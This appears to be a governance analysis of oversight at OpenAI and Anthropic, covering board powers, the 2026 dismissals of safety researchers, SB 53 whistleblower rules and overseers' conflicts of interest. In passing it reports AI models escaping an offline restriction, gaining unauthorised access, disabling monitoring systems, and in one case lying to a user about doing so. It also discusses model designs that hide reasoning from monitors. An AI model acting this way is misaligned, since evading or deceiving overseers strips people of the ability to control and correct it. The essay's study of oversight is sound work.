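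The executives' decision to give up a planned release is some evidence for trust-based oversight, since there is no public sign that directors forced it. But the circumstances made caution easier than usual. OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its models had accessed government websites, and politicians from both main US parties were backing limits on AI. Releasing an unsafe model under that much scrutiny would have been very risky for the executives, so their decision is a poor guide to what they would do with less scrutiny and a competitor about to launch.

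The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI announced in early September that the model had reached "critical" capability in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new weaknesses and attack well-defended systems without human help. Under the 2025 rules, leadership did not need the SSC's consent, so the release does not show that the committee approved it or examined the evidence closely. Its members may simply not have objected.

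OpenAI could remove that ambiguity by requiring the SSC to vote on every model at the "critical" level and publishing the result. A recorded vote would also make members more careful, since each would have to answer for the decision if something went wrong. They could use outside evidence, such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Directors who get such results directly from the institute do not have to rely on leadership's summary.

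Training incidents give a committee even less time to act. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more precautions in place.

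No board could have met in time to stop that run, but a board could have decided in advance who may shut down a run and how quickly. It could also ask afterwards why more than two hours passed between the alert and the shutdown. Engineers may have needed the time to understand what had happened, or nobody on duty may have been sure they had the authority to stop an expensive experiment. In the second case, a standing instruction from the board would easily fix the problem.

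The longer suspension differs because a committee has time to review the decision to resume work. Mint attributes the suspension to the company and names no director. An overseer would want to know who judges whether the new precautions are good enough, because the executives who want to resume training are also best placed to declare the problem solved.

The July break-in at Hugging Face also came before any release that the SSC could have halted. CBS News describes the break-in but does not report when OpenAI's directors learned of it, a date that is central to judging them. Boeing's directors did little after the first 737 MAX crash partly because management told them the fleet was safe. OpenAI's directors could have been in the same position if leadership had filtered the early reports.

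### A new director and other boards

OpenAI has also appointed Paul Christiano to both of its boards and to the SSC, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is also a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Christiano's appointment addresses the problem of information because he can read a safety evaluation and notice which tests are missing. A director without technical training would struggle to do that. In 2023, the directors relied on Sutskever for such knowledge, and he reported to the chief executive they were judging. But OpenAI promised the attorneys general that at least two of the Foundation's directors would stay off the company's board, and Christiano does not count toward that number because he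 sits on both boards. He will also need staff, time and access to raw results, since one expert cannot check everything that a large company's safety teams produce.

Taylor testified that OpenAI's board unanimously rejected Musk's 2025 takeover bid, which Bloomberg puts at $97 billion. But OpenAI's leadership also wanted the bid rejected, so the decision is little evidence of whether the board would stand up to Altman.

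Anthropic has had no public confrontation like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's scaling policy in force in 2025 required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the directors presumably approved the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause. If they did, one of their most important known safety decisions that year gave leadership more freedom. They may have accepted Jared Kaplan's argument against Anthropic pausing alone.

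Anthropic itself disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, and CBS News reports no action by the trustees or the board in response. Chief executive Dario Amodei likewise decided to call publicly for the industry to slow down, but his statement did not commit any overseer to do anything.

The lack of known conflicts at Anthropic does not show that its board is compliant or content. Passages from Sutskever's memo and Murati's texts became public only because Musk sued OpenAI. Directors elsewhere may have delayed models or warned executives in private, and a board that persuades its chief executive early has no dispute to disclose. Meta's directors also have less reason to force a confrontation, because Mark Zuckerberg could vote them out afterward even if he lost.

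### Toner's view three years later

Toner returned to the subject in November 2026 on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. Asked whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she said that of course she would and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report on the interview. She also said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people with more points of view.

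Her argument does not depend on whether Altman is honest. A sincere chief executive can be wrong about a model, and a company may replace a careful leader with a reckless one. Altman made a similar point about Musk at the trial, testifying that OpenAI was founded partly on the belief that no one person should control artificial general intelligence, however good their intentions. She and Altman disagree about whether OpenAI's board was able to act as a check on him in 2023 and whether he let it.

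The principle also applies to the people who supply a board with evidence. In 2023 the directors stopped trusting Altman largely on the word of two other executives, Sutskever and Murati, and much of what Sutskever told them came from Murati. When both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, the directors lost the support of their main witnesses as well as their staff. Sutskever has since said that secondhand knowledge can be useful but should lead to further investigation. If the board had interviewed Kwon and the others named in the memo, it would have had several witnesses of its own, and some of them might have been willing to explain the decision to their colleagues.

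## Cases of safety staff in conflict with company leadership

Safety researchers also supply a board with evidence, but executives can fire them quickly. The way a company treats its safety staff therefore affects what its board can learn. Most of the publicly known disputes happened at OpenAI. It may treat its staff worse than other developers do, or its former employees may speak publicly more often.

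### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which counted eight recent departures of people known for their safety concerns. Nobody outside management seems to have had the job of checking whether the team got its 20%.

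That April, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims that the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about the company's security with the board. OpenAI has denied that his warnings led to his dismissal.

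Employees who left OpenAI also had a financial reason to stay quiet. Under the company's exit agreements, they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up equity so that he could speak freely. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after they became public.

The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about confidentiality agreements, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter that Senator Schatz's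 office published, senators asked OpenAI to whom its whistleblower channels reported. The answer matters because a hotline that reports to the chief executive's staff will not help a board learn of concerns about the chief executive.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, also changed heads repeatedly. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later ran the team, moved to recruiting in 2025, and Altman advertised for a new head that December. Each move may have had an ordinary reason, but a head of safety who stays for a year has little time to earn the board's confidence, and executives can reassign someone without having to justify a dismissal.

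### A dispute over readable reasoning

The dismissals of October 2026 followed a technical dispute. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people or monitoring software can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model plans to cheat. A developer can instead design a model to reason more internally and write down less. This may improve the model's performance, but it gives the people overseeing the model less evidence of what it is doing.

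Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper that argued for keeping chains of thought readable, with Wang among the co-authors. In summer 2026 Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

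The fullest account of the dispute is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

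OpenAI's staff also disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

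On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked in a letter what OpenAI had done to assess whether "opaque recurrence" and other changes to Astra would affect oversight of its agents. By then, someone had apparently leaked the design, which was a trade secret but also a matter of legitimate public concern.

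### The leak investigation and the dismissals

OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks. It had reason to worry about espionage as well as leaks by employees, because authorities had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The security team questioned several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. Some of those chats used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

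About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | He had communicated with METR through unapproved channels and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
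| **Balesni** | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property |
| **Wang** | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

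OpenAI disputes parts of this account. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself a problem. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not specify the misconduct or link the dismissals to METR.

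### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the leak and said it had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo from the board, but OpenAI had never raised the allegation with them.

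The former employees, who did not ask for their jobs back, wanted OpenAI to honour its September promise to embed outside assessors, to stop pursuing designs that make models harder to monitor, and to let safety researchers keep talking to outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on what contact with those experts was allowed.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that nobody had lost a job for raising concerns, and that the company would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. They committed OpenAI to embedding outside assessors and agreed that preserving monitorability required an industry-wide commitment.

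OpenAI's expressed support for the recommendations is weak evidence about the dismissals because, as thezvi argued in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company would have expressed it whether or not it meant it. He thought that only signals that required a sacrifice from OpenAI, or were otherwise credible, would reassure the remaining staff, although he accepted that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it knows about former employees.

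The SSC has made no known public reply. OpenAI has described its powers over safeguards and releases, so it may have no formal say over dismissals. But its members are directors, and they could ask for the investigation file, interview the three and question the board member Balesni consulted. They could then publish a conclusion without the confidential details. So far, only the executives who made the decision are known to have judged it.

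### What remains unproven

No public evidence identifies the person who leaked the information about Astra. All three researchers deny it, and so does Greenblatt. The disappearing messages may have hidden something improper, but people also use such messages to limit the damage if someone steals their phone or, as Sutskever did in 2023, to prevent a leak. Companies still have a reason to dislike them, because investigators can't check deleted chats and innocent employees can't use them to clear themselves.

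The claim of retaliation is also unproven. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that he believed the company had dismissed him because of these warnings. He could observe how his managers reacted, but he could not see their deliberations.

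OpenAI had tolerated much criticism until then. While employed there, Balesni wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy to be allowed to say so. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development. Employees evidently did not lose their jobs for public criticism alone, though they may have lost them for criticism combined with close outside contacts.

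The public facts would also fit mixed motives. The investigators might have found real breaches of policy, and leaders might have punished the three employees more harshly because they already found them difficult. Even Balesni said that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation combined with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The SSC could test for selective punishment by comparing the three with other employees who used Signal for work or had unneeded access to an executive's email. If OpenAI gave those employees only warnings, it would have to explain the difference.

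The researchers' concern about monitoring does not depend on the answer. OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so.

### A resignation at Anthropic and the record at Google

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) noted that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. Within days of his resignation, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing the most advanced research.

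A hotline would probably not have helped Coxon, because people who run hotlines look for broken rules and his warning concerned the direction of a whole industry. A board or trust can respond to that kind of objection only by reconsidering the company's strategy. Directors could still learn from such cases by interviewing every departing safety researcher without executives present.

No comparable dismissal of a safety researcher at Google DeepMind is publicly known. The closest case was elsewhere in Google, which in February 2021 dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead its Ethical AI team. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had left in a dispute over a research paper. As at OpenAI, the company said the employee had broken information rules,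 while critics saw the dismissal as retaliation. Employees who gather evidence against their managers often have to handle sensitive information, so companies will keep facing cases in which both descriptions are partly true.

### Trust and independence

Safety researchers need access to unreleased models, internal designs and incident logs, and leaders decide who gets it. A leader who expects a researcher to pass secrets to outsiders will deny that researcher access, much as the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model tells a tough board nothing. But a researcher who keeps leaders' trust only by never objecting is of little use to the board. The protections companies could offer researchers differ in how they handle this problem.

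Having safety staff no longer report to product executives would help with disputes over resources. Leike could have taken his shortage of computing power to someone who wasn't responsible for launching products. The change would have helped Korbak less, since he says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A separate safety department still has a manager who can dismiss people, and Boeing's certifying engineers still faced pressure after a similar move.

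A protected channel to the board would let directors hear about a problem without waiting for executives to report it. Aschenbrenner reached the board and says he suffered for it, so safety staff also need protection after they use such a channel. A reasonable design would send reports to someone who works for the board, forbid executives from trying to identify the sender, and give directors a deadline for replying. The same protection should cover inquiries that the board starts. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the investigation after Altman's return in 2023 gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

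The board could also require a committee's consent before management dismisses a safety researcher, one form of the job protection that Caputo proposed. In October 2026, this rule would have forced OpenAI to give its reasons and evidence in writing to people outside management. It could have helped the company too, because a finding by independent directors would be more convincing than a statement by the executives who made the decision.

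Such a rule has drawbacks. A company that suspects espionage cannot wait weeks, so management would need the power to suspend someone and cut off their access immediately, and the committee would rule soon afterwards. Employees who performed badly might raise a safety concern to make themselves harder to dismiss. Part-time directors cannot review every departure, so the rule might cover only senior safety staff and anyone who had formally raised a concern in the past year. It should also cover demotions and the closure of whole teams, or executives could get rid of critics by reorganising.

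Clear rules for talking to outside evaluators would take fewer resources and might have prevented much of the October dispute. As an invented example, suppose a researcher values a useful call with METR at 1 and would count losing their job as a loss of 200. If there is a 1% chance that the call breaks an unwritten rule and leads to dismissal, the expected loss is 2, and the researcher does not make the call. A written rule that cuts the chance to 0.1% lowers the expected loss to 0.2, and the call becomes worthwhile. Unclear rules can therefore deter researchers from talking to evaluators even if nobody in management intends it. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. The board could check his claim with an anonymous survey.

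Good rules would name the approved channels, state who can authorise an exception and how quickly, and protect people who make an honest mistake. Those channels should keep records that the board's investigators can read. Anthropic has announced part of such a rule. Its staff should share information with METR's embedded researchers, except for certain categories, including model architectures, that are excluded because of the risk of leaks. This tells employees what they may share, but it excludes the subject that most worried Korbak and Balesni. METR's researchers could measure how readable a finished model's reasoning was, but they might not learn about a less readable design until the company had built it. A board that adopts such an exception should have its own representative who is allowed to see the designs.

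### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the most capable AI models if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include most safety researchers, but it leaves out a salesperson or outside contractor who discovers a danger.

The law forbids a developer to punish covered employees for certain disclosures, or to prevent those disclosures through a contract or policy. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

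- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised attack or crime, or a model evading control.
- The developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by failing to follow the safety framework it has published.

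Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required because the model lacked long-range autonomy. An employee who had reported the same suspicion on reasonable grounds would be protected even if OpenAI's reading of the framework was correct.

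Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure depends on who receives it as well as on its subject. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators or the general public.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report these dangers and violations anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

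This gives directors a legal right to information that executives might prefer to withhold, but it has gaps. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and a quarterly summary could reach the board almost three months too late. Executives also receive the reports unless they are among the accused, and a detailed technical complaint from a small team may reveal who wrote it. Concerns that employees raise in other ways, such as the proposal Balesni posted on Slack, do not have to reach the directors.

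The law probably requires reports to go to the directors of OpenAI Group, but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's chair should see the reports anyway under OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, though the company could remove any doubt by sending every report directly to the committee.

### Whether the law would have covered these cases

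SB 53 did not exist in 2024, so applying it to the earlier disputes only tests its design. The table assumes that each person was a covered employee.

| Conduct | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| **Leike's complaints about computing power** | Probably not, unless he linked the shortage to a specific danger or a broken safety commitment |
| **Aschenbrenner's warnings to the board about security** | Possibly, if directors count as people with authority over him and the danger was catastrophic |
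| **Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring** | Plausibly, if he described a specific danger to someone on the law's list |
| **Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with METR and Greenblatt** | No, because outside evaluators are not on the list |
| **Wang's support for a slower pace of development** | Not as a public petition |
| **Coxon's public warning** | No, and he resigned, so Anthropic did not dismiss him for it |

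If Korbak sued, he would first have to show that his protected warnings probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. To meet this demanding standard, the company would have to produce the details it has kept from the public. But it might succeed by proving that it dismissed him for using an unapproved channel to METR, even if he used that channel to improve the investigation.

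SB 53 therefore gives safety staff more protection when they talk to the state than when they talk to evaluators their employer has invited in. The difference could matter at OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and has obstructed the state's inquiries. No court has tested these allegations. But an attorney general who cannot get information from a company has good reason to welcome it from employees. Executives who would rather hear employees' concerns first could offer the same protection to those who speak to the board or to an approved evaluator.

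OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general may also affect dismissals. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, considers the most important of 20 concessions to be the rule that safety and security decisions must be based only on the mission. OpenAI can avoid that rule when it dismisses a safety researcher by describing the dismissal as an ordinary personnel matter. If its directors reviewed the October dismissals as a safety question, they could not count the commercial value of a secret design in the company's favour, but they could still consider the danger of a reckless developer or a hostile government obtaining the design.

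## Financial stakes and divided loyalties of overseers

Many employees of AI developers own unvested shares, which they forfeit if they leave too early. A dispute over safety can therefore cost a researcher far more than a salary. Directors and trustees may also have competing interests, such as owning shares, running another company, advising a government, being related to the chief executive or holding strong beliefs about AI. Not all of these interests favour faster releases, so a board has to work out what each one favours before it chooses a remedy.

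### Pay in shares and pay in cash

When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it said that companies often pay directors in shares to align their incentives with stockholders'. It now plans to pay its own non-employee directors $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. About three-quarters of their basic pay will then be in stock.

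The trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors receive $400,000 a year in cash. They may not own Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions. Trustees and directors earn similar amounts, but halving the share price would reduce the value of a director's yearly stock award by $162,500 without affecting a trustee's pay.

Owning shares can make an overseer more careful, because a scandal would lower the share price, but it gives them little reason to prevent harm that would fall on people outside the company.

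The founders hold the largest stakes, and one of them has a safety job. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to prospectus figures published by Financial Express. That count includes some options and stock units. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, his holding was worth roughly $23.5 billion before the cost of exercising any options. The founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which would leave Kaplan with about $4.7 billion. Even a founder who planned to give everything away might want a high share price so that the charities would receive more.

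### What a delayed release could cost an employee

In an invented example, a safety researcher at Anthropic has 10,000 unvested shares, worth $970,000 at $97 each. She thinks a new model needs three more months of testing. If the delay lowers the share price by 10% and the price stays down until her shares vest, she loses $97,000. A drop of that size would not be unusual, since the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed about 13% lower.

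An overseer might hold $970,000 in unvested shares. If the share price falls but recovers before they vest, she loses nothing. If executives dismiss her for objecting, she loses all of it. A 10% chance of dismissal therefore costs her as much on average as a certain 10% fall in the price. Unvested shares probably discourage objections more through fear of dismissal than through worry about the share price.

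A company can reduce safety researchers' fear of losing their shares by letting a dismissed researcher's shares continue to vest until independent directors have reviewed the case. Executives already get similar protection. If Anthropic dismisses its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, without cause, his contract gives him a year's salary and some additional vesting.

When people can sell also matters. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, according to The Tech Portal. That period ends in mid-May 2027. A long-term owner could ignore a brief fall in the price, but someone who plans to sell that week would lose money, so directors should examine release decisions made shortly before then especially closely.

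When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees were waiting to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. This gave many of them a financial reason to sign the letter demanding his return, although it does not show why any particular person signed.

When a company holds regular share sales, each sale matters less to its employees. OpenAI's staff sold shares worth $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). A researcher who has already sold $2 million of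 shares can more easily risk the value of the rest. But every sale also adds a date on which employees want the share price to be high.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation oversees a company that accounts for most of its wealth. At the end of 2025 its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. A 10% fall in the value of its equity would cost it $14 billion, more than 340 times the amount it gave away.

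This could influence the Foundation's directors even if they weren't greedy. They could sincerely argue that $14 billion would pay for a lot of medical research, so delaying a model would lead to deaths. The argument may be correct in some cases, but they could make it against every expensive delay, and a board that always accepted it would never stop a release.

The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it significant additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents this link between the Foundation's resources and the company's long-term value as an advantage. In purely financial terms, the warrant makes risk-taking more attractive, because it pays nothing if the price rises ninefold and a lot if it rises elevenfold. But the long wait encourages caution, because a delay of a few months should hardly affect the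 eventual price, while a disaster could destroy it.

OpenAI promised two attorneys general that the company's directors would ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. The OpenAI Foundation is one of those stockholders, and most of the same people sit on both boards. They must disregard the value of the Foundation's shares when they decide safety questions for the company, but they may also be responsible for the charity's assets, which include those shares. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

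The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares and putting the money in a broad mix of investments, since it would then lose far less by halting a release. It could probably sell much of its stake and keep control, because its right to appoint the company's directors is separate from the stake. However, selling so many shares would take years, and the Foundation would give up any later rise in their value.

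Anthropic may have a smaller version of the same problem. It has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $55 billion at the offering price, to a public benefit fund, according to Head Topics. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, will be one of the fund's first managers. He cannot own Anthropic shares himself, but if the fund keeps its shares, he will help manage a charity whose wealth depends on the share price.

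### Directors with other businesses

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. When Altman was dismissed, the director Adam D'Angelo also ran Quora, whose app Poe offered models from OpenAI and its competitors. Directors like these may want better models soon because their own companies use them, but they may also welcome a delay if OpenAI is about to launch a product that competes with theirs.

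Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, according to KSL: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump. A drug company benefits from models that are good at biology, and the same ability can make a model dangerous. Narasimhan might therefore be too willing to release such a model, or his experience with drug regulators might make him stricter than other directors. No public evidence shows that his job has affected a decision. If he recused himself from a decision about such a model, Liddell would have to decide alone.

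Investors can have even more conflicted interests. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, and Google also trains competing models. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring (The Decoder, *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*) and bought Anthropic shares in a private sale in November 2026. Anthropic limits its strategic partners' influence by giving them mostly non-voting shares, but it still needs computing power, and suppliers can put pressure on it without having votes.

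An outside job can also make an overseer more independent, because someone with a secure career elsewhere can oppose the chief executive without worrying about losing a director's fee. When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board, he was a professor and ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, according to OpenAI's announcement.

### Paul Christiano's government job

According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Paul Christiano is a director of the Foundation and a member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios reported in September 2026 that he was joining both boards. Under the Foundation's account, he should count towards the two Foundation directors who OpenAI promised the attorneys general would not also be directors of the company.

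Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations is sensible because a harsh finding about a competitor's model could help OpenAI. But it also means the government cannot use one of its most experienced specialists for work he is unusually qualified to do.

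His recusal may still leave him free to work on a technical standard for the whole industry, which would affect OpenAI without being specifically about it. He may also know other developers' secrets from earlier evaluations, and he will still know them when he joins discussions at OpenAI. The announced recusals cover only his government work, so the SSC needs its own rule for what he does when OpenAI and his other employer disagree. The Foundation also did not announce whether he still has equity from his years as an OpenAI employee.

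### Family and old colleagues

Anthropic's board chair, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. She is also the company's president, and so one of the executives the board oversees. Only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees, so she does not help set her brother's pay. But she sits on the nominating committee, which reportedly must consent before Anthropic can appoint or remove the seventh director. She may therefore help choose the person with the deciding vote in a dispute between her brother and the directors the trust elects.

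KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for a Nasdaq exemption because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption lets the company put a founder on the committee, even though the trust was meant to restrain the founders.

As with co-opted directors, her loyalty could protect her brother whether he wanted to delay a model or rush one. She could step aside whenever the committee considers candidates for the seventh seat. Anthropic would lose little, since others can judge them.

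Recusal is less practical for friendships. Some of Anthropic's seven founders met more than a decade ago, according to The Straits Times, and they have worked together for years. If everyone who liked the chief executive withdrew from decisions about him, few of the people who know the company best would be left to decide. It is easier to ensure that enough directors have no such history.

### What each remedy fixes

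| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Colleagues know which opinions to question, and some people avoid new conflicts | Advisers may exaggerate more, as in the experiments with jars of coins |
| **Recusal** | The person with the conflict does not vote | The board loses expertise and may have too few voters |
| **Divestment** | The overseer no longer gains from a higher share price | Good candidates may refuse the job, and friendships and beliefs remain |
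| **Fixed pay** | Pay does not depend on profits or releases | The overseer may still want to keep a well-paid job |
| **Disinterested trustees** | People without shares choose some of the directors | Trustees depend on others for information |
| **Term limits** | Overseers leave before they grow too close to leadership | They take their experience with them |
| **Cooling-off periods** | Overseers have less reason to please a future employer | A small pool of experts gets smaller |

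Disclosure takes little effort, and a board must know about a conflict of interest before it can choose any other remedy. Recusal suits occasional conflicts, such as a contract with a director's other company. Divestment or fixed pay is better when a director holds shares in the AI developer, because almost every important decision affects the share price and the director would have to withdraw from nearly all of them.

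Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but short terms don't limit total time in office. Shah has been chair since June 2023. A trustee who needs colleagues' votes every year has a reason not to annoy them. A single term of perhaps five years would remove that reason but would also make a poor trustee harder to replace.

A two-year cooling-off period between government evaluation and work at a developer would have prevented Christiano's latest move, joining the SSC, which had few members who could judge technical tests. A narrower rule could ban commercial jobs for two years but allow oversight roles with fixed pay.

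Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, people with a great deal of Anthropic stock could override trustees who are not allowed to own any.

### Overseers with nothing at stake

Overseers may do their job poorly if they gain nothing from doing it well. A trustee, for example, receives $400,000 whether they read every safety report or none. People without ties to the industry may also struggle to understand the reports, since most experts on advanced models gained their expertise at a developer and have shares or friends there. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

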